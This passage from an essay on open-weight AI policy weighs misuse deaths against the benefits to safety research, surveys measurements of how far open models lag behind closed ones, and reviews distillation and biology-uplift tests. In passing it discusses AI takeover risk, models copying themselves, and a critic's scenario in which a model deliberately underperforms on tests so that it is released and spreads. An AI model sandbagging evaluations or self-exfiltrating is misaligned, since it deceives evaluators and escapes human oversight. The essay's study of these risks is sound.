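One critic objected that terrorists could already do much more damage than they do, using simple and cheap methods, and that hardly any of them try to maximise deaths. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk substantially. But a few slightly competent attempts would be enough for the estimate to hold, and Greenblatt did not see how anyone could be confident that there would be none. Another critic thought 0.1 per cent was too low.

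Greenblatt values each life at between $1 million and $10 million, which puts the cost of the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubts that open weights would add that much to the economy. But Greenblatt gives more weight to a larger danger, a roughly 30 per cent chance that advanced AI will escape human control and take over. Outside researchers can retrain open models and examine their internal calculations, which helps them work out how to keep AI under control. Open models also show the public what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths, but calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and would not campaign for release. Greenblatt also thinks people who fear an AI takeover should not campaign against release.

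This comparison depends largely on the size of the later danger. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people on average, which is about 1.6 billion of the 8 billion alive today. If open models reduced that toll by one part in 16,000, they would save 100,000 lives. They could plausibly help safety research that much, but they could also plausibly do as much harm by helping outsiders build more powerful AI, a drawback Greenblatt accepts as probable. Nobody can measure effects this small, and Greenblatt does not try to estimate them.

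In Greenblatt's account, the main benefit of open weights is safety research, not a balance of power. That benefit remains even when open models lag behind the frontier, because researchers can learn a good deal from a year-old model. One critic noted that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Smaller models become dangerous later, and their developers can more easily leave virology out of the training data. Greenblatt replied that people do use a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and would probably move to larger models, but agreed that the value of further releases was very uncertain. If the critic is right, much of the research benefit is available without the danger, which would be a good reason to release trailing models even if they did nothing to restrain anyone's power.

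### Where Greenblatt would turn against release

Greenblatt thinks open weights would probably become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves to new machines and keep themselves running without human help. With less certainty, Greenblatt adds a threshold for models that can speed up research into new biological weapons. Greenblatt also opposes releases that reveal important new techniques to other leading developers. Even beyond these points, Greenblatt doubts that campaigning against release would be worthwhile, partly because companies and governments would probably stop releasing such models anyway.

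A critic questioned that expectation, arguing that a dangerous model might deliberately perform badly in its developer's tests, leading the developer to release it by mistake. The model could then spread across the internet by itself, which would be uncontrolled deployment.

The first threshold may be closer now than it was in 2025. Willison mentions that Kimi K3 has designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. This is the type of work Greenblatt had in mind, though one project does not show that open models speed up AI research by half.

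In August 2025 Greenblatt applied the same reasoning to gpt-oss-120b and guessed that its release would cause about 2,000 extra deaths in expectation, a fiftieth of the earlier figure. The new estimate is for one release in a world where other developers are already publishing similar models, and Greenblatt gave only a 25 per cent chance that the model had reached the level OpenAI itself treats as high risk for weapons. Greenblatt added that the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only company releasing such models. Because the baseline moves as more models are released, many developers could each truthfully report a small addition while the total approached 100,000.

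Others doubted even the smaller number. One critic thought gpt-oss-120b was too unreliable to pose any real risk, and a biologist noted that written tests don't measure the manual skills laboratory work requires.

### If the frontier pulls away

Some forecasters expect trailing open models to be neither much of a check nor much of a danger. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon surpassing humans at everything. It says almost nothing about open-weight models, and a critic asked why. In the scenario, a frontier model of February 2028 can plan how to create "mirror life", an organism built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Such an organism could destroy the biosphere. If open models trail by a year, anyone could have that ability by February 2029.

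Kokotajlo replied that a year is already a long time in AI, and that once AI is improving itself, a model a year behind becomes irrelevant. By the time the public had such a model, governments and companies would be running huge numbers of superintelligent systems. Those systems would probably detect terrorists before an attack, and would be able to limit the damage if they failed to prevent one. Kokotajlo also thought that too few groups want to build a devastating virus for today's weaker open models to matter much, but would change that view after learning of ten groups that wanted to build one and lacked the expertise.

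In the earlier model, very fast progress reduces the longest useful lag to almost nothing, so open models no longer check concentrated power. The danger of misuse also disappears, because the frontier systems shorten the defence delay. But those defences consist largely of surveillance by whoever controls the superintelligent systems, so people would be safe from one another's open models only by depending on the most concentrated power anyone has ever held. Kokotajlo even thought it realistic that the leading project would attack rivals that posed a real threat.

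The critic asked for surveys or research to support the claim that trailing models become irrelevant. Kokotajlo said the claim followed from the speed of progress in the *AI 2027* scenario, cited the scenario's research, and said a survey would be worth little because so few people had thought seriously about the question. Kokotajlo also stressed not being confident about any of this. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* places the *AI 2027* forecast towards the fast end of the paper's range, with only about a 20 per cent chance that events move faster than the scenario's median.

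Open models matter more if progress is slower. The critic argued that deliberately slowing frontier development could increase the danger of misuse, because people would keep using existing open models while the world waited longer for powerful defensive AI. A slowdown is now a real policy question. In late July 2026, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Slower frontier development would give trailing models longer to act as a check, but it might also delay the defences on which Kokotajlo's reassurance depends.

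### Waiting for the first serious harm

Scott Alexander reached a more relaxed conclusion in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He writes that open weights might make the difference between people being "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Customers of a closed model use it on the company's terms, while people who have the weights own what they use. He doubts that open release can last, but sees no need to fight it now.

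Alexander expects open models to stay about six months behind closed ones. If the leading companies learn to control their AI but open models remain dangerous, the closed systems will have six months to warn people and prepare. Alexander also thinks open weights are less dangerous than they seemed in 2016, when Alexander and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. They expected then that anyone with the algorithms could compete at the frontier. Today, people who download a model can use it but usually can't build the next one.

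Alexander also observes that governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but act forcefully after the first serious harm. He therefore thinks campaigners should press for early action only where waiting for that harm would be too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. He excludes hacking because, although criminals might cause billions of dollars of damage with open models, he expects governments to ban such models long before the internet collapses.

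Alexander thinks bioterrorism will follow a similar course. On Wikipedia's list, the median attack by a non-state group killed no one. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax attack that would have killed one person might kill two. The government would then panic and impose a ban.

The best objection, which Alexander names, is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that perhaps nobody will attempt one while the models are only slightly helpful. The first AI-assisted attack could then be a catastrophe. Alexander replies that better tools will probably encourage more people to try, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm governments.

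Alexander and Greenblatt differ partly because Alexander looks at the typical attack, which kills nobody, while Greenblatt estimates an average that comes almost entirely from rare, enormous attacks. If open models caused one COVID-sized pandemic every 300 years, the next two centuries would have an even chance of passing without one, yet the expected toll would still be 100,000 deaths a year. A history of failed attacks is therefore weak evidence against Greenblatt's estimate.

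A ban would also come too late for models that people already have. In the earlier example, biological defences needed another 18 months to catch up with a model that was already six months behind the frontier. The ban would have to apply outside the United States too because, as Alexander notes, the best open models come from China.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI* favors a longer lag, with open models one or two years behind the frontier, so that the world has time to evaluate and prepare for the biggest risks. It considers terrorists a smaller worry than a hostile state such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions. That lag would make biological misuse less likely, but a two-year-old model would be little help to a country that feared a rival's military lead.

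### Wanting open models at the frontier anyway

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) rejects any deliberate lag between open and closed models. Its author, Ben Brooks, is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and formerly led public policy for Stability AI, which makes the open image generator Stable Diffusion, according to his AI Frontiers profile. In August 2025, Brooks saw an unspoken consensus forming in favor of such a lag. OpenAI had released gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, and Meta, long a champion of open release, was suggesting that it might keep its most advanced models closed.

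Brooks says this arrangement would lead to "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to use AI for much of their work but could only rent it from a few companies. If useful applications require frontier models, Brooks argues, people need equally capable open alternatives. Brooks therefore accepts the first premise of the argument, at least for those applications, and treats it as a reason to release better models.

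Brooks also accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equally capable closed one, and that nobody can recall it once it is released. But a developer's safeguards are only one of many defences. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix software, and laboratories that make DNA to order can check what customers request. Brooks would restrict a model only if there were strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost. Brooks would also accept compulsory testing by outside evaluators before release.

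This puts a heavy burden of proof on one side. Strong evidence of a rare catastrophe may not exist until the catastrophe has happened, and the prediction of digital feudalism is speculative too. Brooks answers that societies don't usually restrict a general-purpose technology because of unproven risks, and that outside testing would give governments an early warning. Brooks also judged in 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that judgment applied to the models of the time, and after more than a year of progress it is a poor guide to today's.

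Some of Brooks's evidence for the benefits of openness does not depend on open models being at the frontier. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Many of these presumably started from older or smaller models that trailed the frontier. The counts show that people find such models worth adapting, but not whether those people could do without the leading companies.

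Brooks concedes that the best models may not stay open in any case. If progress continues to require enormous spending, only a few rich companies will be able to train them, and perhaps only those with other profitable businesses will give them away.

### The letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, these positions became part of a policy dispute. According to Willison, Microsoft organised the open letter in defence of open weights. NVIDIA and many other companies signed it, and Amodei replied for Anthropic. Both sides oppose a ban, but they disagree about what to fear and what to do.

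| Question | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Who might gain too much power? | A few providers of closed models | Authoritarian governments, above all China's |
| What would prevent it? | Open weights, which create competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers | Restrictions on selling chips to China, and action against large-scale distillation |
| Whom does wide access help? | Defenders, who need models comparable to the attackers' | At least as likely attackers, especially in biology |
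| What role should testing play? | Open testing by many groups, with protections tied to demonstrated harms | Mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed |

The entries on concentration are about different kinds of power, so both could be right. The letter recommends saving frontier models for the hardest problems and using cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. If most work can be done with those cheaper models, open models can lag far behind the frontier and still restrain prices. Brooks's demand for equally capable alternatives would then apply to a much smaller part of the economy.

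Amodei's measures could weaken this check as a side effect. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Amodei says it lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the US frontier despite having fewer chips, and acknowledges that many of these developers release open-weight models. If the United States stopped distillation, those models would probably fall further behind, which would reduce the danger of misuse but also leave customers with weaker alternatives. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for narrower laws against unlawful copying.

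The letter discusses attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, while Amodei discusses them in biology. The earlier example gave opposite results for these two fields, but it assumed a short defence delay in cybersecurity, which is not certain. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* quotes Anthropic's warning that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months.

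Both sides want testing but differ on what should follow from it. The letter would tie protections to demonstrated harms, while Amodei wants tests for cyber, biological and control risks before any sufficiently capable model comes out. He does not specify what should happen to an open model that fails. If the developer could not release it, the policy would in effect ban dangerous open models. Astral Codex Ten therefore calls Anthropic's position ambiguous, noting that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei replies that testing should settle the matter and that new training methods may make open models safer. He also accepts that the tests would have to be global to be effective, which means persuading China to join.

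Almost everyone involved has money at stake:

- NVIDIA, AMD and Intel sell chips, and benefit when more organisations run their own models.
- Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, as do smaller signatories such as CoreWeave and Together AI.
- Meta and Mistral have released open-weight models, and restrictions could prevent them from releasing more.
- DoorDash, Uber and many of the start-ups on the list buy AI or build products on it, so they gain from lower prices.
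- OpenAI and Google sell closed models that compete with open ones, but both also release open-weight models and have reason to oppose new restrictions.
- Anthropic sells closed models. Cheaper open rivals could take its customers, and distillation lets competitors learn from its work.

A few signatories, such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, are non-profit organisations with a long commitment to open technology. Amodei's position doesn't always match Anthropic's interests. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, though he points out that a ban would protect Anthropic from competition. OpenAI and Google likewise signed a letter in favour of their own competitors. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't make the claims false.

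### Judgements without a common scale

None of these writers has measured both dangers on the same scale. Greenblatt estimates the deaths from misuse but not how far open models would reduce the chance of an AI takeover. Forethought calls the risk of a coup "alarmingly high" without giving a probability. Davidson ranks coups above bioterrorism based on which scenario is easier to believe, and gives no figure that a reader who disagrees could dispute.

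The available figures can look more reliable than they are. The simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* produce percentages, but one of their main inputs is a set of guesses about how far AI software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. Davidson explained in an online discussion that the guesses came from asking various people and then having others review the answers. Davidson called the results "especially speculative" and accepted that a wider range would be fair, which would make very fast progress more likely.

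The forecasters' agreement is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Finnveden co-wrote the report on coups with Davidson and later commented on Davidson's calculation, and Forethought thanked Kokotajlo as a reviewer. People who review one another's work may reach the same conclusion because they share assumptions.

Much of the disagreement is about things that people can measure. Alexander's case depends on a lag of about six months, and Greenblatt's depends on models actually helping amateurs in a laboratory. The letter assumes that customers will switch to a cheaper model that is good enough. Reasoning alone can't confirm any of these, or show whether a government behaves differently when its opponents have a model that trails its own.

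## Measurements of how far open models trail

Scott Alexander's figure of about six months is near the middle of the published estimates, which range from about two to ten months. The estimates differ mainly because analysts test different skills and disagree about when an open model has caught up.

### Months behind and points behind

An open-weight model's lag can be measured as the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026.

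The alternative is to measure the difference in score between the best open-weight model and the best closed model on the same day. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

The two measures can move differently. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December. The gap in points stays still for a while, then jumps when a leading developer releases a better model. K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, before its weights were public. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, three points below the leader. By 4 December it was 11 or 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests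 behind that index, which may explain part of the increase, but Fable 5.2 had also come out in the meantime.

In the earlier model, the danger of misuse depends on the months, and the check on concentrated power depends on the points.

### The published estimates

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap on the index was 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. At times there was no gap. Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, as level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

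In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since the start of the year. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, so a model could pass the test and still probably be the weaker one. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

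Raschka's figures for December 2026 show a lag of 93 days for K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Amazon had posted Ergo only two days earlier. A customer who won't use a Chinese model faces a lag of almost six months, and so would everyone else if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of two groups that have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills. In July 2026, it reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a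 simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses its way in a long task.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the institute's findings, reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity in October 2026. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

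The longest recent estimate comes from a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first passed a threshold to when an open-weight model did. This gave about 110 measurements. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

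With all these methods, an analyst can measure how long a gap lasted only after an open model has closed it. As of 3 December, no open-weight model had reached Fable 5.2's score of 368, and nobody knows how long that will take.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about how to treat nearly equal scores. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130. Epoch treated the difference as noise, which made the lag zero. Raschka, who uses a different index and requires an equal or higher score, puts the same model 71 days behind.

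Leaked test questions probably matter more. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a public benchmark's questions and answers. They can also adjust a model until its score on a particular benchmark rises. Both are harder when the questions are secret. Epoch suspects that developers of open models do more of this than developers of closed ones, and warns that its estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

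Private tests also have weaknesses, some of which exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through an outside host that promises not to store data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI has had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics benchmark, which could have helped its closed models. The analysts who studied the 17 benchmarks still speculate that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, because the big closed developers have more business customers and more varied data to learn from.

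An open model's lag can also differ by skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but similar in cyber to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four in cyber. Epoch's estimates instead show a longer lag in cyber, at six to seven months, than overall, at four. These estimates cover different models at different times, and they don't establish that open models are generally better or worse at cyber than at other skills. None gives a separate lag for biology, where a long defence delay would matter most.

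A developer can also choose to make a model lag further in some capabilities than in others. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights.

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on the Intelligence Index, puts the lag at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. The analysis of 17 benchmarks finds that the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. These starting points are less than four weeks apart, but between them DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka puts only 130 days behind. Much of the improvement on the chart therefore happened in a single month, and the choice of tests probably explains the rest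 of the disagreement. Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but that increase is well within the uncertainty of its first estimate.

Most of this evidence fits a lag of three to six months in general ability in late 2026. The lag is likely longer on unfamiliar problems and long tasks.

### What a lag means in capability

How much three months matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's latest figures, the time horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

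Suppose open models follow the same curve as closed ones, but *L* months later. The closed frontier's time horizon is then longer than theirs by a factor of

2^(*L*/3.6).

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a lag of three months is 0.83 of a doubling, so the leading model's time horizon is 2^0.83, or about 1.8, times as long as the open model's. The table gives this factor for Raschka's three months, the middle of Epoch's cyber estimate and the middle of the estimate from private benchmarks. The third column shows the time horizon of an open model that trails a 27-hour model by each lag, because Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

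| Lag | Factor | Open model's time horizon | Factor if the doubling time halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours | 3.2 |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 | 8 hours | 12 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 5 hours | 32 |

The closed model can do a job of more than three eight-hour working days. An open model three months behind can do a job of nearly two days, and one nine months behind can do a job of a little over half a day.

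The last column matters because progress may be speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The baseline is March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At double the pace, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 1.8, and a three-month lag would cover as much progress as six months do now. The factor would be 2^(3/1.8), or about 3.2. This is only an illustration, because METR's estimate is for one company and the 3.6 months may already include some of the acceleration. But open models could stay three months behind and still become a weaker check, because the longest useful lag shrinks as the frontier speeds up.

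The assumption that open models follow the same curve may overstate their abilities. In METR's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released more than eight months earlier. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on Epoch's general index, 145.6 to 142.0. This is only one model, but the results of AISI's simulated attack also suggest that open models fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

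The formula has other weaknesses:

- **Equal factors are not always equal steps.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found it much easier for models to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises more evenly, so the problem is smaller for today's models.
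- **The ratios are firmer than the hours.** In another reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, changed how METR estimates the time people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- **The doubling time depends on the tasks.** In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That change alone would raise the factor for three months from 1.8 to 2.0.

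The tasks are also more clearly defined than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's method with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Work that calls for judgement is harder still to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The factors in the table therefore compare open and closed models on software tasks with checkable answers, and may not apply to running a business or planning a military campaign.

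### Models the public cannot use

The lags above exclude models that developers haven't released, so open models trail the true frontier by more than these figures show. Raschka and Epoch both acknowledge this limit.

There is little dated evidence of how long developers hold models back. Epoch's data include one clear case, in which OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. If a developer today had an unreleased model four months ahead of the public frontier, an open model three months behind that frontier would be seven months behind the unreleased model. The leading model's time horizon would then be 3.8 times the open model's, rather than 1.8 times.

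Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent example of a model that the public could not use. AISI tested it in April 2026 and found one of the largest jumps in cyber skills it had seen since it began testing in 2023. Measurements of the lag that cover only public models exclude it.

The delay may also be much shorter. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commentator dprkay (2026) discusses METR's work at Anthropic and looks at a chart that includes unreleased models under code names. Two of them scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. This evidence is weak because it depends on guessing which models the code names refer to, and the chart covers only one company. A three-week delay would raise the factor only to 2.0.

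Developers of open models also hold them back. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it posted the weights, so it was slightly closer to the frontier than the people who downloaded the model.

Unreleased models matter more for some kinds of power than for others. A company can't charge the public for a model it doesn't sell, so the public frontier is a reasonable measure for market power. But a group seeking a decisive lead could use its best model in secret, and its opponents would have to match a capability they might not know existed.

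### Distillation and dependence on the leaders

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may be one reason the lag isn't longer. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, only enough access to ask it many questions. Some abilities cost less to acquire this way than by trial and error.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts. It made a larger accusation on 10 June, in a letter to the US Senate's banking committee. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of holding about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through roughly 25,000 fake accounts. Each account averaged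 about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy customer might make, which may help explain why such campaigns are hard to stop.

Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, that Alibaba had not answered their request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Even if Anthropic's figures are exactly right, they only count exchanges and don't measure how much of any Qwen model's ability came from Claude.

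Later events provide a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. American companies strengthened their defences against it, and for more than two months after K3, no Chinese developer released a new flagship model. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes how this raised suspicions that Chinese models could not advance without distillation, and treats the subsequent release of K3.1 Pro as a counterexample. Moonshot had already attributed K3's gains to its own design. But according to Maier, K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned, and outsiders can't tell how well the new defences worked. The episode suggests that an open developer can keep improving a strong model for a few months under tighter restrictions, but it doesn't show whether that developer could stay three months behind for years.

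If open developers do rely on distillation, the check on leading companies depends partly on access those companies control. A leading company could widen the lag by closing suspicious accounts, showing less of a model's reasoning, or not selling its best model. It can also keep its methods secret. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

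Leading developers lose sales when they withhold a model, so while they compete for customers they have good reason to keep offering their best. A company or government that wanted to seize power would care less about sales and would probably keep its strongest model private. Outsiders then couldn't distill that model, or train their own models on its outputs, when they most needed something comparable. Distillation is therefore more dependable for supporting price competition than for protecting against a decisive lead. Withholding models would also give defenders more time before similar capabilities became public, so it could reduce both the danger of misuse and the check on concentrated power.

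### From benchmark scores to power

Benchmarks usually compare one copy of each model on the same task, but power also depends on how many copies someone can run. Open models are cheaper to run. In AISI's simulated attacks, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The price of one attempt with Opus would therefore cover about 71 with the DeepSeek model. However, a leading developer with its own data centres could still run far more copies than almost anyone who downloads an open model.

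People who have to use their own hardware also face a longer lag. The leading open models are too large for a home computer, and Epoch reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. With a 3.6-month doubling time, a full year's lag is about a tenfold difference in the length of tasks models can complete.

A lag in months does not show whether an open model is good enough for a particular purpose. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes a market in which open models greatly reduce the cost of tasks they can already do, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. An open model that trails by six months may be adequate for a hospital that wants to summarise patient notes but inadequate for a ministry defending its network against the newest model.

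## Tests of what open models add to misuse and uncontrolled deployment

An open model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Researchers test whether a model is dangerous by giving it harmful tasks under controlled conditions and comparing the results with what an attacker could do without it.

How much an open model adds to misuse depends partly on who the attacker is. A model that adds nothing to a state weapons programme might still help an amateur a great deal. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists six things about the attacker that testers should specify in advance: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't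 show it is safe.

### A deliberately dangerous gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to build the most dangerous version of it they could, to learn what someone else might build after the release. They gave one copy web access and trained it on tasks related to biological threats, and they trained another to solve hacking puzzles.

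The main comparison was with o3, a leading closed model also made by OpenAI. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Two open-weight rivals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' capabilities in biology but would not advance them substantially. They also noted that o3 itself fell short of the level OpenAI treats as high risk. Both findings counted in favour of release.

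The rivals' scores support the first conclusion, since anyone could already download R1 or K2. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI could watch o3's users and turn them away but can do neither with gpt-oss. An open model that only equals a closed one can therefore still give a banned or suspicious user capabilities they couldn't otherwise get.

The severity of the worst case is also hard to estimate. Few people who download a model have OpenAI's staff or computing power, so most would produce something weaker than OpenAI did. But they can keep trying for as long as they have the weights, and they will have better training methods than OpenAI had in 2025.

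### Novices in the laboratory

OpenAI's biology test graded written answers, whereas an attacker would have to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet.

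In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. That is roughly four people against five, too few to show a difference either way. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

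AI helped much more when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often did even better, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

So a model can do well on written biology questions long before it can guide a beginner through an experiment. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with human experts is therefore little evidence of whether an amateur could make a weapon with the model. Estimates such as Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year also depend on open models significantly helping amateurs, an effect the laboratory trial did not find.

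However, the trial used models from mid-2025. Open models had caught up with those by about mid-2026, even assuming a lag of ten months, the longest of the recent estimates, and closed models have since moved well beyond them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

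None of this shows that these models provide such help. But if they need their safeguards, an equally capable open-weight model would be dangerous without them, even if it arrived ten months later. A ten-month lag from February 2026 ends in December 2026, but the measured lags don't cover biology specifically, so an open model may not have reached that level yet.

### Breaking into Firefox for $1,000

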